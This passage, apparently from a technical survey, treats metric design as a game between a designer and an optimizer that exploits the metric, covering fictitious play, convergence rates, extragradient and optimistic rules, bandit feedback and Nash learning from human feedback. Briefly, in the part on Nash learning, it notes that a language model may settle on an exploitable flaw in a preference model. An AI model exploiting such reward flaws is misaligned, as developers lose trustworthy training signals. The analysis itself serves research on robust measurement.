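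Suppose ties go to check A and exploit a. The designer then runs check A for 5 rounds, B for 3, A for 21, B for 9 and A for 47. Play from round to round never settles, and the runs tend to get longer, but the averages approach the equilibrium. At the end of the three runs of check A, after 5, 29 and 85 rounds, the gap is 0.40, 0.17 and 0.12.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap of the averages goes to zero in every finite zero-sum game. Moon's *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) shows that the averages still need not approach a single pair of strategies. Suppose the optimizer has a third exploit that does 0.9 damage whichever check is running. The value of the game is then 0.9, and running check A anywhere between 70 and 90 percent of the time is an equilibrium strategy for the designer. Moon's theorem implies that the designer's average will never settle on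 one point in that range, however the players break ties. This does not hurt the designer, because every point in the range is equally good.

A more serious weakness of fictitious play is that anyone who knows the record can predict the next move. An optimizer that does so can answer A with b and B with a every time. The designer then settles into running B once in every four rounds, so its average strategy is exactly the equilibrium mix, yet the damage is 1.5 per round. Robinson's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that both players use fictitious play. Multiplicative weights avoids the problem only as long as the designer's random draw stays hidden from the optimizer.

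### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's proof also shows that if the players have m and n options, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For the two-check game the exponent is −1/2, so ten times the accuracy takes 100 times as many rounds. With ten options each, the exponent is −1/18, and ten times the accuracy could take 10^18 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game.

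*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample. Each player picks a number from 1 to n, and one player wins a unit from the other if the numbers match. A designer faces this game if each of n checks misses exactly one exploit and all the exploits are equally damaging. Daskalakis and Pan broke every tie between best responses so as to slow convergence, and the gap then shrank only as t^(−1/n). But their simulations with random payoffs suggested a rate of t^(−1/2), which left open whether the slowdown came entirely from how ties were broken.

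It did for that game. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved in 2021 that the rate is t^(−1/2) if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. Their result allows the damages to differ, so it also covers the two-check game.

But the conjecture is false even without ties. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten options per player in which the only tie is in the first round and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays within one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the copies partly cancel each other's progress.

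*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then showed that this kind of slowness has no limit. For every whole number k from 2 upward, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with no ties after the first round. At k = 4, each player has 20 options, and ten times the accuracy takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The proof is machine-checked in Lean. Nobody yet has a general description of the games in which Karlin's rate holds. It is also unknown whether a game with n options can be as slow as Daskalakis and Pan's example without the specially chosen ties that example relies on.

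The convergence rate matters to a designer because the list of possible checks and exploits is usually long. Looking at the whole record is better than patching the last exploit, but in a large game the average could still be far from equilibrium after any realistic number of revisions.

### Shapley's game

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages of fictitious play can fail to converge. In Lloyd Shapley's 1964 counterexample, each player has three options, which can represent a designer's checks 1, 2 and 3 and an optimizer's exploits 1, 2 and 3. The designer earns 1 by catching an exploit with the check of the same number. The optimizer earns 1 if its exploit's number is one higher than the check's, or if it plays exploit 1 against check 3. All other payoffs are zero.

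| Designer's payoff, optimizer's payoff | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 | Exploit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Check 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Check 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time. Under fictitious play, the optimizer moves one step ahead of the designer's most common check, the designer eventually follows, and the optimizer moves ahead again. Each stretch of constant play ends only when a new option overtakes the most common one in the record. In the long run, each stretch is about 1.47 times as long as the one before (the exact factor solves λ³ = λ² + 1). Each stretch therefore makes up about 32 percent of the history when it ends, which is enough to keep the averages from converging.

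If the optimizer also lost 1 every time it was caught, and the designer also lost 1 for every successful exploit, this would be rock-paper-scissors with new labels, and Robinson's theorem would apply. So the averages can fail to converge just because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. This matters for metric revision because an inspector may earn credit for catching a hospital out without the hospital losing anything, and an AI system's reward need not be the exact opposite of its developer's.

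No-regret rules also guarantee less in such games. Joint play over time approaches a looser kind of equilibrium, in which neither player would have gained by committing to one fixed option. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that this condition can hold even when every option played is always worse than some alternative. However, a no-regret designer still loses on average no more than the worst-case value of its table of losses plus its regret per round, whatever the optimizer wants, because the proof of this bound uses only that table.

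### What a designer would average

The averaging theorem is about probabilities, so the simplest way to use it is to draw a measure at random. A designer who has kept a record of all past measures can pick a past round, with equal chances, and use that round's measure or mix of measures. After 10,000 rounds of no-regret play in the two-check game, no exploit does more than about 0.79 damage on average against this draw. As with any mixed strategy, the designer must make a new draw each round and keep it hidden. A developer could apply the same idea to AI training by drawing a scoring rubric at random for each answer.

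A published weighted sum of the checks can limit damage as well as the hidden draw does if the damage from each exploit is linear in the weights. For example, if the designer scores everyone on 75 percent of check A plus 25 percent of check B, exploit a does 0.75 units of damage, the same as under the hidden draw. But many exploits have a threshold. If exploit a stops being worthwhile only once check A has more than 80 percent of the weight, the 75 percent weight does not prevent it, and it does the full 3 units of damage. The hidden draw would still limit the damage to 0.75.

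*Boosting*, a method that combines many mediocre classifiers into a good one, is a working example of such an average. Freund and Schapire describe it as a game in which one player picks a classifier each round and the other puts more weight on the training examples that earlier classifiers got wrong. Suppose that, for any weighting of 1,000 examples, the first player can find a classifier with a weighted error of at most 40 percent, which need not be much better than a coin toss. The regret bound for multiplicative weights then implies that 346 rounds are enough for a majority vote of the chosen classifiers to get every example right.

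The vote averages the classifiers' predictions, not their parameters, and for neural networks these are very different operations. For example, a network that multiplies its input by u and then by v returns the input unchanged both when u = v = 1 and when u = v = −1. Averaging the parameters of these two networks gives u = v = 0, a network that always returns zero, while averaging their outputs gives back the input.

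The averaging theorem does not cover averages of a network's parameters, because the network's payoff is generally neither convex nor concave in them. Engineers who train image generators do average parameters, often with good results, but the theorem does not explain why this works. A designer who wants the theorem's guarantee for a series of neural reward models would have to keep the old models and draw one of them at random each time. Averaging their scores would be enough only if the damage were linear in those scores.

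## Update rules under which the latest round converges

Drawing an old measure at random gives a designer the guarantee for average play, but many designers, such as exam boards and hospital regulators, usually have to publish one current measure. Average play is also hard to achieve when the optimizer is a large neural network. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, call averaging the weights of neural networks prohibitive, and a developer who kept every past version instead would have to store and run them all. Even when a strategy is just a table of probabilities, Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, note that averaging in a large game means storing and updating a second copy of it.

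*Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022) gives another reason to care about the latest round. If a learning rule is used to model how people behave, only the latest strategies describe what they are doing.

Plain gradient steps circle or spiral outward in the xy game because no part of the step points toward the equilibrium. Several small changes to the update rule add a component that does.

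### Looking one step ahead

In the *extragradient* method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, both players take a trial step and look at the slopes there. They then go back and take the real step from their original position, using the slopes from the trial point. In the xy game, the trial point is

x′ = x − hy, y′ = y + hx,

and the real step moves x to x − hy′ and y to y + hx′. Each player therefore responds to where the opponent is about to be. The slopes at the trial point have already turned slightly, and this is enough to bring the real step inside the circle.

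Substituting the trial point into the real step gives (1 − h²)x − hy for the designer and (1 − h²)y + hx for the optimizer. The squared distance from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴,

which is below 1 for every h between 0 and 1. With h = 0.1, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.61 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 1,000.

Simultaneous steps gave the same two figures when each player had a penalty for extremes with m = 0.1. An extragradient step of size h on this payoff is identical to a simultaneous step with a penalty of m = h. But a penalty pulls the players toward a point that somebody has to choose, whereas extragradient steps pull them toward the equilibrium wherever it is.

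With steps equivalent to h = 0.1, play in the two-check game that starts 0.1 from the equilibrium gets within 0.01 of it after about 463 rounds. Larger steps converge faster up to h = 1/√2, which cuts the squared distance by a quarter each round and achieves the same improvement in about 16 rounds. A designer who revises a measure only ten times could still remove about three quarters of the initial distance, though only in a game this simple and with a well-chosen step.

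This rule requires an extra measurement in every round. The designer has to announce a tentative measure, let the optimizer adapt to it, and then return to the previous measure. An exam board that pilots each new exam does something similar, but the pilot helps only if schools adapt to it as they would to the real exam.

### Using the last change as a forecast

*Optimistic* gradient descent-ascent, which goes back to Popov (1980), replaces the trial step with a forecast from the last two rounds:

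xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2hyₜ + hyₜ₋₁,

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2hxₜ − hxₜ₋₁.

This is an ordinary gradient step, except that the designer uses yₜ + (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) in place of yₜ. The designer assumes that the optimizer will repeat its last move. If exploit a made up 20 percent of the gaming two rounds ago and 30 percent in the last round, the designer reacts as if it were already 40 percent.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the latest round converges under this rule when the payoff is a matrix version of xy. *Interaction Matters* (2018) improved the result to an exponential rate, with a step size that does not depend on the desired accuracy. In the xy game with h = 0.1, the squared distance eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.9899 per round. This is slightly faster than extragradient and takes half as many measurements.

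Unlike extragradient, optimistic steps are also a no-regret rule, as Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng point out. An optimistic designer therefore keeps the guarantee on average damage even if the optimizer learns in some other way. Convergence of the latest round is more fragile, because the theorems assume that both players use the rule. If only the designer is optimistic and the optimizer takes plain gradient steps, then in the xy game with h = 0.1 the designer's inward pull almost exactly cancels the optimizer's outward push. After 1,000 rounds the distance is still within 10 percent of its starting value and is growing very slowly. Someone who revises a measure usually can't choose how the other side learns, so this may be the most serious limit on applying these rules to metrics.

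### Pulling toward a reference point

*Anchoring* adds a pull toward the point where play began. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combine it with extragradient. Let zₖ be the pair of positions after k rounds, α the step size, and G the list of slopes with the optimizer's signs reversed. The real step is then

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + (z₀ − zₖ)/(k + 2) − αG(trial point),

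and the trial step includes the same pull. The pull covers half the way back to the start in the first round and about a thousandth of it after 1,000 rounds.

The starting point could be far from equilibrium, but the pull toward it shrinks in the same way as the weight a running average gives each new entry. In the xy game, the algebra shows that the anchored position stays close to the average of all the positions that extragradient would have visited. The players' current position is therefore roughly that average, and nobody has to store old strategies.

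*Regularized dynamics* change the game instead. The players learn on the payoff

xy + (m/2)(x − a)² − (m/2)(y − b)²,

where (a, b) is a reference point, such as the measure and the behavior at the last major revision. Plain steps converge on this payoff if they are small enough, but they converge to a compromise. The compromise lies m/√(1 + m²) times as far from the true equilibrium as the reference does, which is about a tenth as far for m = 0.1 and 71 percent as far for m = 1.

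The players can remove the remaining error by shrinking m over time, or by waiting until play has nearly settled, moving the reference to the current position and starting again. Each move of the reference multiplies the distance by the same fraction. Perolat and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Li and Huang, proved that play under regularized rules in finite games converges at a geometric rate to the equilibrium of the changed game, but the known guarantees for the original game are weaker.

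This table compares the rules in the xy game with steps of 0.1 and a start at x = 1, y = 0.

| Rule | Distance after 100 rounds | Distance after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simultaneous steps | 1.64 | 145 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Anchored extragradient | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| Penalty with m = 1, reference moved every 50 rounds | 0.50 | 0.0009 |

### The latest round is slower than the average

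These figures are better than they would be in many other games, because the players in the xy game influence each other strongly. If the payoff is 0.316xy instead, extragradient with steps of 0.1 is still 0.61 from equilibrium after 1,000 rounds, although the average of its positions is within about 0.014. The rotation that makes the average converge is proportional to the strength of the interaction, but the inward pull is proportional to the square of that strength. Anchored extragradient also gets within about 0.014 of equilibrium, as one would expect from a rule that imitates the average.

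Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) prove in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that whenever the payoff is convex in the designer's choice and concave in the optimizer's, the error of extragradient's latest round after T rounds is at most a constant times 1/√T, compared with 1/T for the average. They also show that no method that applies the same linear update every round can guarantee a better rate than 1/√T for the latest round. Anchoring is not subject to this limit because its pull changes from round to round.

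The rates hold whether error is measured by the length of the slope vector, which is zero at equilibrium, or by the duality gap. Golowich and colleagues must restrict the gap to deviations within a certain distance of the equilibrium, because if a player could deviate to any number, the gap in the xy game would be infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium.

Their upper bound assumes that the players' choices are unconstrained, so it does not cover players who choose probabilities. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved the 1/√T rate for any convex set of allowed strategies, including the set of probability distributions, using either extragradient or optimistic steps with a constant step size.

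The main difficulty in proving that the latest round converges was that the usual measures of error can rise from one round to the next even while play is converging. The proof for extragradient instead tracks the length of the slope vector after removing any part that would push a player across the boundary. This length never increases. A computer search found the original proof, which rests on a polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables. Because the duality gap can rise temporarily under a rule that provably converges, a designer can't take one bad round after a revision as evidence that the process is failing.

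The 1/√T rate is a worst case over all games of a given size. In any single finite game, the error of optimistic steps eventually shrinks by a fixed factor each round, but Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng note that this factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Whether some rule achieves a geometric rate that depends only on the number of options is an open problem, according to Fasoulakis and colleagues.

Yoon and Ryu prove that the gradient norm under anchored extragradient falls as 1/T, and that no method that uses only gradients can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their theorem assumes players can choose any number, but related methods reduce the duality gap at the same rate in finite games.

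### Forgetting the past

Optimistic multiplicative weights adds a forecast to multiplicative weights by counting the most recent round twice when it scores each option. It converges in games with a unique equilibrium and has very low regret. But Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) found in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that its latest round can take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium, even with two options per player and damages between 0 and 1. In their example, δ is a small positive number.

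| Damage | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 0.5 + δ | 0.5 |
| Check 2 | 0 | 1 |

With δ = 0.01, the designer runs check 1 about 99 percent of the time at equilibrium, and the optimizer uses exploit 1 about 49.5 percent of the time. If both start from even mixes, exploit 2 does far more damage, so the optimizer moves toward it and the designer moves toward check 1. Once the designer runs check 1 almost all the time, exploit 1 does more damage than exploit 2, but by at most 0.01 per round, so the optimizer takes a very long time to shift back toward exploit 1.

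Meanwhile, the designer's record in favor of check 1 keeps growing. When the optimizer reaches its equilibrium mix, check 1 no longer has any advantage, but the designer needs about as many rounds again to cancel the record. The optimizer overshoots, and the two begin another loop. Cai and colleagues prove that the duality gap can still be above a fixed constant after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ, so no bound that depends only on the number of options and rounds can hold for this rule. The same is true of optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with several other standard regularizers.

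Optimistic gradient steps avoid the trap by discarding evidence that the designer can't act on. A designer who already runs check 1 all the time can't run it more often, so further evidence in its favor has no effect. When the evidence starts to favor another check, the designer can respond at once.

Keeping the whole record is better when the average matters rather than the latest round, because rules that do so tend to have the best regret. For example, the regret of optimistic multiplicative weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. So a designer who plans to draw from all past measures should keep the full record, while one who has to publish only the latest measure needs a rule that gives old successes less weight over time. Forgetting is not enough by itself, since the patching designer forgets everything except the last exploit and never converges.

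A long memory does not always prevent convergence either. Li and Huang study a form of *regret matching*, the family of rules behind the strongest poker programs, that keeps its full record of regrets. They prove that its latest round converges to an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Near a unique equilibrium, the rate is geometric if the rule's step size, which adjusts during play, settles below a certain limit. Li and Huang could compute where play ended up in 184 of their 216 random games, and the step size settled below the limit in all 184. This does not contradict Cai and colleagues, because the geometric rate depends on the game and can be very slow.

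### Seeing scores or seeing exploits

So far, the players have known how every option would have done in each round. Real designers often see only the result of the check they ran. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this limited feedback, making the latest round converge is strictly harder than making the average converge. The proof uses games like this one, in which each entry is the probability of one unit of damage.

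| Probability of damage | Exploit 1 | Exploit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Check 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The designer's right mix depends on ε, which the designer does not know. The designer should run check 1 about 59 percent of the time if ε is 0.05 and about 43 percent if it is −0.05. But the optimizer's equilibrium strategy is an even mix whatever ε is. Against that mix, both checks let damage through exactly half the time, so the designer learns nothing about ε from the results.

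If the optimizer's mix is off by d, ε changes the results of check 1 by about 2dε, and the designer needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/(dε)² to detect it. If the optimizer keeps experimenting, with d close to a half, the designer can detect an ε as small as about T^(−1/2) after T rounds. But d must shrink for the latest round to converge. If d shrinks as T^(−1/4), the smallest ε the designer can detect is about T^(−1/4). If d shrinks faster, the designer can detect only a larger ε, and if it shrinks more slowly, the optimizer's error is larger. So T^(−1/4) is the best rate both can achieve together.

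The limit is a little better if the players care only about the expected gap and accept an occasional bad round. Suppose they explore together in a fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds and play their best guess in the rest. This gives them about T^(2/3) rounds of exploration, which is enough for an accuracy of T^(−1/3), and the chance of a bad round is also about T^(−1/3).

*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gave the first rule that reaches the T^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors, in every round with high probability when the players do not coordinate. The rule adds a penalty that grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero, and weakens the penalty over time. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) obtained the same rate in games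 where the choices in one round also affect the situation in the next, provided play keeps returning to every situation.

A designer who can see which exploit the optimizer used can estimate each entry in the table separately, using the results for that pair of check and exploit, so ε no longer disappears when the optimizer mixes evenly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the latest round can then converge as fast as the average, at least in its dependence on the number of rounds. All the rates below are for the duality gap and leave out logarithmic factors.

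| What the players see | Latest round | Average | Rounds needed for a tenth of the gap in the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| How every option would have done | T^(−1/2) with optimistic steps | T^(−1) | 100 times as many |
| Own results only, with high probability | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 times as many |
| Own results only, expected gap | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/2) | 1,000 times as many |
| Own results and the opponent's choices | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |

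A regulator who sees only that patients are faring worse corresponds to the second row, while one who audits hospitals and finds out how managers met the target corresponds to the last. Similarly, a developer who reads an AI system's answers learns more from each round than one who tracks only an overall quality score. The theory suggests that money may be better spent on finding out what the optimizer did than on revising the measure more often.

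The rule in Hait and colleagues also needs few revisions. Both players hold their mixes fixed for a period, estimate the table of damages from what they saw, solve the estimated game with the same kind of penalty, and then start a period twice as long. In 10 million rounds they use only 24 mixes. The penalty keeps every option in occasional use, which matters because a player can't judge the current pair of strategies without knowing how the alternatives would do. In experiments on two simulated wildlife-protection games (61 options against 21, and 39 against 35), the rule ended with a smaller gap than five other methods. However, the proven bound grows with the square of the number of options and applies only when both players follow the rule.

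### Nash learning from human feedback

Developers of language models have begun to use these rules when they train on human preferences. The usual method fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. The model scores each answer, and under the *Bradley–Terry* assumption, the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this rules out cycles of preference, which can occur in reality.

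Suppose that two thirds of people prefer a short answer to a detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed answer to a cautious one, and two thirds prefer the cautious answer to the short one. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. A model that kept moving toward whichever answer beat its current one would cycle through all three.

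*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the problem as a zero-sum game between two models, each rewarded when people prefer its answer. At equilibrium, a model's answers win at least half the time against any other model's. In the example, the equilibrium model gives each kind of answer a third of the time.

The paper's main method, Nash-MD, is a regularized rule that trains the model against a blend of itself and the initial model. When the model is a table of probabilities, its latest round converges to the equilibrium of a game that includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model. A second method, Nash-EMA, borrows from fictitious play and uses a moving average of past parameters, which the averaging theorem does not cover for neural networks. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), such methods can use more kinds of preference data,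 but they are harder to optimize and need careful, conservative updates for the latest round to converge.

Both players here are language models, and the program that predicts human preferences stays fixed while they train, so this differs somewhat from the contest between a designer and an optimizer. Convergence therefore means reaching the equilibrium of that program's predictions. If the program has a flaw that a model can exploit, the rules above may help the model settle on the exploit.

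Later work has tried to weaken the conditions for convergence. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves last-iterate convergence with high probability for the Online IPO method when the model has adjustable parameters instead of a table of probabilities. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) cites a version that uses extragradient steps.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, without the penalty, the duality gap of the latest round under optimistic multiplicative weights shrinks geometrically after an initial period. As in the work on forgetfulness, the rate depends on the game. The result also requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a positive probability. No such equilibrium exists if some answer does worse than another against every rival,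 and a language model can produce many such answers.

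## Games between neural networks: missing equilibria, limit cycles and false attractors

The convergence theorems so far assume a payoff that is convex in the designer's choice and concave in the optimizer's. Every finite table of damages meets that condition, but games between neural networks generally don't. A network's behavior depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, in such a complicated way that the payoff can have many separate hills and valleys for each player.

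Without the condition, the order of moves can matter even when both players choose optimally. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses the payoff sin(x + y) as an example. Suppose each player can choose any angle. If the designer commits to x first, the optimizer can choose y to make the sum 90 degrees, for a damage of 1. If the optimizer commits to y first, the designer can choose x to make the sum 270 degrees, for a damage of −1. The min-max is therefore 1 and the max-min is −1. They would have to be equal at an equilibrium, so no pair of angles is an equilibrium.

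Randomizing closes the gap here, as it did in the two-check game. A designer who draws x uniformly from the circle has an average loss of 0, whatever the optimizer does. For neural networks, however, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over networks, and training normally produces a single network.

### Local solutions when one player moves first

Finding a global equilibrium is NP-hard in general even when one exists, so most work looks for local ones. A *local Nash point* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by a small move while the other stays put. Jin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target when one player moves first and the other responds, and they propose the *local minimax point* instead. At this point, the optimizer cannot gain by a small move, and the designer cannot lower the damage by a small move once the optimizer has made its best small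 adjustment. The adjustment may be larger than the designer's move, but it must shrink to zero as the designer's move does.

Their example is

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

at x = 0, y = 0. If the designer moves to x = 0.1 and the optimizer stays, the damage falls from 0 to −0.01, so this is not a local Nash point. But the optimizer's best reply to x = 0.1 is y = 0.25, which raises the damage to 0.0525. A designer who expects a reply stays at 0, and the point is a local minimax point.

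Whether gradient descent-ascent (GDA) finds this point depends on the players' relative speeds. In continuous time, play converges to it if the optimizer adjusts faster than the designer, circles it if the speeds are equal, and spirals outward if the designer is faster. Jin and colleagues prove that as the optimizer's relative speed grows without limit, the stable points of GDA become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. This suggests that a designer should give the optimizer time to adapt between revisions.

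The order can also be reversed, so that the optimizer moves first and the metric responds. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In the standard formulation, the generator commits first and the discriminator responds, so the generator, which corresponds to the optimizer, should move slowly.

Local minimax points do not always exist. The designer's best commitment may also be a point where the payoff's slope in the designer's own variable is not zero. Jin and colleagues show this with the payoff 0.2xy − cos y, which the designer minimizes over x from −1 to 1 and the optimizer maximizes over y from −2π to 2π. The designer's best commitment is x = 0, which limits the payoff to 1, and the optimizer reaches that value at y = π or y = −π. If the optimizer is at π, the slope in x is about 0.63, so the designer lowers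 x. An optimizer that makes only small adjustments stays near the same local maximum, and play settles at x = −1 and y ≈ 2.94.

The damage there is only 0.39, well below 1, but an optimizer that jumped to the other hill, at y ≈ −3.34, would cause damage of 1.65. Testing a measure only against small variations on a known exploit can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

The designer can avoid this trap if someone can find the optimizer's best reply to each measure, including replies far from the current one. Jin and colleagues prove that small gradient steps against such replies lead to a point where the worst-case damage is nearly flat, up to an error that depends on how good the replies are. In the example, the slope changes sign whenever x crosses 0, and small steps keep x close to 0. Patching also responds to the latest exploit, but it moves all the way to a new measure each time.

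### A cycle that attracts play

In the plain xy game, extragradient steps (a trial step followed by a real one) turned circles into inward spirals. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that this success does not survive a small change to the payoff. They use

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where ε is a small positive number. The added term rewards the optimizer for moving y away from 0, but only as far as 1 or −1.

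In continuous time, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x + ε(y − y³). The squared distance from the center then changes at the rate

2x(−y) + 2y(x + ε(y − y³)) = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

The rotation cancels, as in the xy game, and what remains pushes play outward when y is between −1 and 1 and inward when it is beyond them. For small ε, each turn is nearly a circle of some radius r. Over a full circle, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. The two pushes balance when

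r²/2 = 3r⁴/8, which gives r² = 4/3.

The outward push is stronger inside a radius of about 1.15 and the inward push is stronger outside it, so play approaches a cycle of about that radius from both sides. The only *critical point*, where both slopes are zero, is at the center, and play moves away from it. Hsieh and colleagues call a set like this cycle a *spurious attractor* because it attracts play but contains no critical point.

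They prove that a large family of learning rules cannot avoid such sets. The family includes GDA, extragradient, optimistic steps and their alternating versions. The theorem assumes that the players' choices are unbounded, that the gradients are smooth, that the gradient estimates are correct on average with limited noise, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Under these assumptions, if the steps are small enough and play starts close enough to an attractor, play converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired.

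Shrinking steps matter because extragradient's inward pull is proportional to the step size h, while the outward push near the center is proportional to ε. With a fixed h somewhat larger than ε, extragradient reaches the center. Steps that shrink toward zero eventually become smaller than any given ε, and the pull is then too weak to overcome the push. For ε = 0.1 and a fixed h = 0.01, the same averaging puts the cycle at a radius of about 1.10 under extragradient and 1.21 under simultaneous GDA.

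Reaching the center would not solve the game, though, because the optimizer could then raise the damage from 0 to ε/4 by moving to y = 1 or y = −1. If the optimizer may randomize, the game has an equilibrium in which the designer stays at x = 0 and the optimizer chooses y = 1 or y = −1 with equal probability. None of these rules can find it, because each has the optimizer play a single value of y in each round.

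Hsieh and colleagues also tried adaptive methods such as Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, and several methods that use the curvature of the payoff, but these failed on their small examples too. Averaging the positions could make play settle, but not necessarily at a critical point. In another game, a good and stable solution lies inside a cycle that repels play, so noisy runs are unlikely to reach it.

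*Reasonable* rules can also fail when the game has just one critical point and it is a good one. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) constructs such a game. Both players' losses grow without limit far from the center, so the players are not strictly opposed and neither benefits from moving ever farther out. Close to the critical point, the players' slopes match those of the earlier xy game with a penalty of m = 1, and play that gets there can converge. But this region is a disc that can be made arbitrarily small. Outside it, the game is identical to one with no acceptable place to settle, so a rule that never enters the disc behaves the same way in both games.

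### A table of damages hidden inside two networks

Sometimes the payoff looks irregular only because of how the networks turn parameters into choices. Suppose the designer in the two-check game adjusts a number s, which sets the probability of check A to p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The optimizer adjusts a number t, which sets the probability of exploit a to q = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The damage is still p + 3q − 4pq, but it is no longer convex in s or concave in t.

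If both players follow their slopes in s and t in continuous time, the probabilities change as follows:

rate of change of p = p²(1 − p)²(4q − 1),

rate of change of q = q²(1 − q)²(3 − 4p).

These are the replicator equations for the same game, with the factors p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) squared. Play moves more slowly near the edges but still follows closed curves around p = 3/4 and q = 1/4.

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies a broad class of such games, which it calls *hidden bilinear games* because the payoff is linear in each player's hidden strategy when the other's is fixed. It proves that play cycles in the two-by-two case and can be recurrent in larger games. With discrete steps and S-shaped functions like the one above, play can diverge from the equilibrium.

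The paper also gives conditions that keep play away from false equilibria, which have no meaning in the hidden game. These can arise where a network's output stops responding to its parameters. For example, suppose that increasing s first raises the designer's use of check A to 60 percent, then lowers it, and much further along raises it to 90 percent. A designer who starts on the first rise gets stuck at 60 percent. The optimizer moves entirely to exploit a, and the damage settles at 1.2 instead of 0.75, which is worse than if the designer always ran check A.

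### How hard it is to find a resting point

A more modest goal is to find any *approximate resting point*, where a step of GDA moves both players by less than a small amount ε. Such a point always exists if the payoff is smooth and each player's choices are bounded. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that finding one can still be *PPAD-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a class called PPAD. The standard problem in that class is to find another endpoint in an enormous collection of one-way paths, given the start of one path. Another endpoint must exist, but following the path to it can take exponentially many steps.

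Their proof relied on *coupled constraints*, in which one player's choice limits what the other may choose, as when two departments share a budget. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that this coupling alone can make the problem PPAD-hard, even if the payoff is only a matrix version of xy. Most contests over a measure have no such coupling. For example, an exam board can set any exam regardless of what the schools are teaching.

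*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each player has a fixed range for each of its numbers. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to payoffs that are sums of products of at most two numbers, with each number in at most three terms. If every product paired one of the designer's numbers with one of the optimizer's, the payoff would be a matrix version of xy and the problem would be easy. The difficulty comes from products of numbers belonging to the same player, such as two settings of one measure that only work together.

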